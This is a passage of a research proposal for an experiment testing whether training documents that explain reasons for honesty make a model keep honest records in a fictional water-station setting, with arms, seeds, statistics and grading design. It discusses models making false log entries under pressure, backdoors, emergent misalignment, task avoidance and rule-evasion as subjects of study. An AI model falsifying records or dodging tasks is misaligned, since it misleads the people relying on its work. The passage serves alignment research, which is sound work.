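| Explained | Reasons for keeping honest records | |
| Bare | Nothing | The whole effect of adding explanations, including their length |
| Bare with placebo text | True but irrelevant details about the stations | The content of the explanations, apart from length and computation |
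| Bare with subrules | Detailed subrules under each rule | Reasons, as against the same amount of useful instruction |
| Bare with more examples | Further worked cases of the six demonstrated rules | Whether reasons are the better use of the same number of tokens |
| Explained, different value | Equally rich reasons for hospitality to travellers | The lesson about honesty, apart from any general benefit of careful argument |

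All arms except the Bare arm train on the same number of tokens. Comparing the placebo arm with the Bare arm shows the effect of extra text alone, and comparing the hospitality arm with the placebo arm shows the effect of careful arguments, regardless of their subject. A short test on hospitality should confirm that the models learned something from those arguments.

The additional worked cases should be as ambiguous as the demonstrations. Cases in which the clerk accepts a longer closure to stay honest would be a stronger alternative to explanations, as the 164 clear examples in Dispatch showed, but they would also demonstrate conduct that is absent from the other arms. An experimenter who has the resources for a seventh arm should use it for these cases.

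### The steps in order

1. Train a public chat model on some of the documents to find out whether it can learn the setting at all. Baines and colleagues skipped this step at first and wasted both working time and computing time.
2. Check the base model's leanings. Train a control model on ordinary text and the demonstrations, then adjust the closure times until it chooses the honest entry about half the time.
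3. Generate the documents from one shared plan, with a version for each arm, and audit them for differences other than the intended one.
4. Train every arm on its documents, then on the same general chat data, then on the demonstrations. Repeat all three stages with new seeds.
5. Confirm that the arms behave alike on familiar cases.
6. Run the diagnostic scenarios, from the nearest to the most distant.
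7. Test capability, with questions about what the keeper's notes say, ordinary entries that involve no temptation, and a general benchmark.
8. Repeat the last training stage with 2% of the demonstrations replaced by ones in which the clerk makes a false entry to avoid a closure. Run the diagnostic scenarios again.
9. Separately, give the original models further training on unrelated chat and coding tasks, and run the scenarios once more.

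The audit in step 3 needs particular care. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a paper on emergent misalignment, found that the effects of narrow fine-tuning were highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

Step 5 requires evidence that the arms are equal, and failing to find a difference is not enough. The experimenter could require the 95% interval for each difference to lie within 3 points of zero. This is realistic because scores on familiar cases usually vary little between runs. If an arm fails the check, its models have learned the basic task better or worse than the others, and later differences will be hard to interpret.

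The scenarios in step 6 become more distant in five stages:

| Stage | Scenario | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The keeper took a reading late, and marking it as late closes the station | The honest entry has a cost |
| 2 | Two gauges disagree, and entering both figures closes the station | The clerk has read the rule but never seen anyone apply it in a particular case |
| 3 | The gauge works, but the keeper has good reason to think it reads high | No rule covers the case, although the value does |
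| 4 | The clerk edits the log with tools while the keeper argues for five turns | Format and pressure |
| 5 | A supervisor wants a false date in a hospital's dialysis log | The whole setting |

Stage 3 comes closest to the original argument for explanations, that a model that knows the reason can act well in cases its rules don't cover. Independent judges should agree beforehand on which entry the value supports, and nobody who writes the documents or subrules should see these scenarios.

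The experiment would need little compute. In Dispatch, documents had a clear effect on a 12-billion-parameter model but not on one with 4 billion, so 12 billion is a sensible size. Each run would use about 200 million tokens, made up of 50 million tokens of documents, 50 million of ordinary text and 100 million of chat. Four runs in each of six arms would use about 5 billion. Training needs roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total would be 6 × 12 billion × 5 billion = 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations. One data-centre GPU running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about 250 hours. Writing and auditing the six sets of documents would probably take more work than the training.

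### Why the training run is the unit

The claim that explanations improve training is about models that nobody has trained yet, so the evidence for it is a sample of training runs. An experimenter who put 3,000 questions to one Explained model and one Bare model could measure the difference between those two models very precisely, but would have only one run of each kind.

The number of questions can't make up for that. If *p* is the share of honest entries and *m* is the number of questions, then:

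*Variance of one run's score* = *variance between runs* + *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*

Suppose runs of the same arm have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and *p* is 50%. With 3,000 questions, the variance is 25 + 0.83 squared percentage points. With 30,000, it is 25 + 0.08, so ten times as many questions reduce the standard deviation only from 5.08 to 5.01. Two runs of the same arm would still differ by 5.6 points on average. With 3,000 questions, an experimenter who ignored variation between runs would calculate a margin of error of about 2.5 points on the difference. They would then mistake ordinary variation between runs for a real effect.

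*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of training recipes for reasoning, at first compared recipes on the assumption that rerunning a recipe would give the same score. It then tested this by repeating runs, which it compares to measuring one object twice to learn how precise the ruler is. The variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error that studies usually report.

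The variation can be far greater on unfamiliar tests. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. On familiar kinds of sentence, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On unfamiliar questions, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies that the lawyer visited the doctor, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

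This can happen because a model can do well on the training data by taking a shortcut, such as saying yes whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. A model that pays attention to who did what can also do well, and the familiar test hardly distinguishes the two. McCoy and colleagues also describe a 2018 experiment whose training data was designed to fit two rules. For some types of network, different runs strongly preferred opposite rules. Ambiguous demonstrations of honest record-keeping could divide runs in the same way, so repeating the training is more important in an experiment on explanations than in most others.

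Newer models also vary between training runs. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six training runs of a speech-recognition model had error rates within 0.04 points of each other on familiar recordings but up to 8.57 points apart on a different collection. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained a small Llama model five times on the same harmless data with the same settings, and its harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the run. In *weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, some seeds generalised to held-out cases while others failed, and the training loss did not show when the successful runs learned to generalise.

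Repeating only the final training stage would understate the variation. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 very small models on statements about the positions of cities, changing only the seed. They then taught each model a new geometric task using cities from one region at a time, and tested it on questions that combined regions. The models had nearly the same pretraining loss, but their accuracy on the new questions ranged from 7% to 50%. When they fine-tuned seven of the models with fourteen seeds each, the results varied much less, except for models near the borderline.

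The proposed experiment should therefore repeat everything from the document stage onwards. Few researchers can repeat the pretraining of a 12-billion-parameter model, so all arms would share one base model, and the result would strictly apply only to that model. Adding a second base model would be more valuable than adding a second set of test questions.

### How many seeds are enough?

With *n* seeds per arm and a standard deviation of *s* between seeds, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two arms is:

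*Margin* = *t* × *s* × √(2/*n*)

The multiplier *t* accounts for how roughly a few runs estimate the spread. For four seeds per arm it is 2.447, so an assumed spread of 5 points gives a margin of 2.447 × 5 × √(2/4) ≈ 8.7 points. A 12-point gap would then have an interval from 3.3 to 20.7, which excludes zero, while the interval for a 7-point gap would run from −1.7 to 15.7, which includes it. The familiar multiplier of 1.96 is for large samples. Here it would give a margin of only 6.9 points, and the interval for the 7-point gap would wrongly exclude zero.

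| Seeds per arm | Margin if the spread is 5 points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 21.5 points |
| 3 | 11.3 points |
| 4 | 8.7 points |
| 5 | 7.3 points |
| 8 | 5.4 points |
| 18 | 3.4 points |

Four seeds per arm are enough to find a large effect. If explanations truly added 12 points, the experiment would detect the difference about 80% of the time. If they added 7 points, it would detect the difference less than 40% of the time, and it would need about nine seeds per arm to reach 80%.

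The spread of 5 points is a guess. It fits the four Gemma 3 12B controls in Dispatch, but the four 27B controls had a standard deviation of nearly 8 points. Part of that may reflect the different amounts of ordinary text they were trained on. A spread that large would raise the margin with four seeds to about 13 points, so even the 12-point gap would fall within that margin. A few pilot runs of the Bare arm would give a better estimate before the experimenter chooses the number of seeds.

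Published studies vary widely in how often they repeat training. Dubiński and colleagues trained their educational models seven times, and Li and colleagues used four seeds for their main results. Baines and colleagues trained most of their models once because of the cost, but repeated the final stage several times for one 12-billion-parameter model. Kutasov and colleagues don't report how many seeds they used for their honeypot comparison. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* used one seed for each of its 104 combinations of model and dataset, and acknowledges that its error bars don't cover the variation between training runs.

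One seed can also produce a convincing but false trend. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports that, with one seed, its model's error score fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the training set grew. With three new seeds at each size, the average stayed at about 0.040.

### Grading what the clerk did

Using a language model as the judge is risky when one arm has trained on moral arguments, because that arm's models may sound better without acting better. Suppose both arms make false entries 40% of the time, but the judge overlooks 2% of the Bare arm's false entries and 15% of the Explained arm's, because the Explained arm's come with thoughtful remarks about honesty. The measured rates will be 39% and 34%, so explanations will seem to reduce false entries by 5 points when they had no effect.

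The numbers in this example are invented, but real judges have the same weakness. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) found that superficial features of a response can sway language models that judge safety. Apologetic wording had an especially strong effect and could flip a judge's preferences by up to 98%, according to a summary in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). Larger judges were not always more robust, nor were judges that agreed more with humans necessarily harder to sway. Using a carefully chosen panel of judges reduced the problem but didn't solve it.

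*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) searches for such biases automatically. One model rewrites the worse of two answers to appeal to a possible bias, while trying to keep its conclusion the same, and the researchers check whether the judge prefers it more often. One bias they found is a tendency to overrate new or unusual information. A judge that similarly overrated moral remarks would favour an Explained arm. Across seven judges, the biased rewrites raised the average error rate by 6.9 points. Those judges were fairly small open models, but *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that stronger ones, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were also highly susceptible to several biases.

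The water-station test avoids most of this because a script can read the one-line entry. In the stage with tools, the script can check the log directly. Replies that the script can't read need their own column, because counting them as dishonest would penalise whichever arm had more trouble with the format.

Some cases will still need a judge, such as a conversation in which the clerk promises to correct the log later. The judge should see only the actions, in random order and without the name of the arm. The experimenter can test the judge beforehand on pairs of responses that contain the same false entry, one with a moral remark and one without, and should reject a judge that scores them differently.

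### Choosing the best version and fixing the plan

Researchers rarely use the first explanation they write. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, tried seven values passages for their honeypot data. The best score among several versions is usually partly luck. If eight versions were equally good and scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best score would be about 7 points too high on average.

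Each arm should therefore get the same number of attempts. The experimenter could write eight versions each of the explanations, the subrules and the placebo text, and choose the best of each on a set of practice scenarios. The experimenter would then do new training runs with the chosen versions and evaluate the results on a test that nobody had used before. The practice scores would not count toward the final result.

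Before those runs begin, the experimenter should publish a plan that states:

- the main measure, for example the average share of honest entries in stages 2 and 3
- the comparisons that the main conclusion depends on
- the number of seeds, and the rule for excluding a failed run
- the treatment of unreadable replies
- the size of difference that would matter in practice

The second item guards against picking out whichever comparison looks good. With five independent comparisons and no true effects, the chance that at least one would look significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The risk is lower here because the comparisons all share the Explained arm, but it is still well above 5%. The experimenter can avoid this problem by claiming that reasons have their own effect only if the Explained arm beats all three of the placebo, subrule and hospitality arms. That claim needs no statistical correction,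 because each added condition makes it harder to satisfy.

The number of seeds should be fixed in advance, because an experimenter who keeps adding runs until the gap looks significant will eventually find one by chance. The right number also depends on what the experimenter hopes to conclude. Showing that two arms are practically equal, say within 5 points of each other, would take about 18 seeds per arm if the spread is 5 points. That is 108 training runs, or a little over 1,100 GPU-hours at the rate estimated above. With only four seeds, an unclear difference would not show whether there is an effect.

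### What each result would show

In this table, "ahead" means the whole 95% interval for the difference is above zero, and "level" means the whole interval is within 5 points of zero. Results are for the main measure unless otherwise noted.

| Result for the Explained arm | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Level on familiar cases, ahead of all five other arms in new ones | The reasons taught the model something about honesty that helps in new cases and that the same amount of other text did not |
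| Ahead of the Bare arm, level with the placebo arm | Extra text or computation is enough to explain the gain |
| Ahead of the placebo arm, level with the subrule arm | More guidance helps, but reasons are no better than detailed rules |
| Ahead of the placebo, subrule and hospitality arms, behind the arm with more examples | Reasons have an effect of their own, but more examples are a better use of the tokens |
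| Ahead of the placebo arm, level with the hospitality arm | Careful arguments help whatever their subject, perhaps through competence or greater attention to ethics |
| Ahead of the placebo, subrule and hospitality arms in stage 2, level with them in stage 3 | Reasons help a model apply rules it has read, but not act well where no rule applies |
| Ahead in stages 1 to 3, level once tools and pressure are added | The lesson does not carry over to longer tasks, or the models have trouble with the tools; the capability tests should help show which |
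| Ahead at first, level after conflicting data or further training | The advantage is real but fragile |
| Fewer false entries than the Bare arm, but also fewer completed logs | The models may be avoiding the task instead of keeping honest records |
| Behind the Bare arm | Explanations did harm, possibly by giving the model grounds to argue its way around a rule |
| Neither ahead, level nor behind | The experiment was too small; a gap of 3 points with a margin of 8.7 is compatible with anything from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 12 |
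| Every arm near 100% | The test was too easy to compare the methods |
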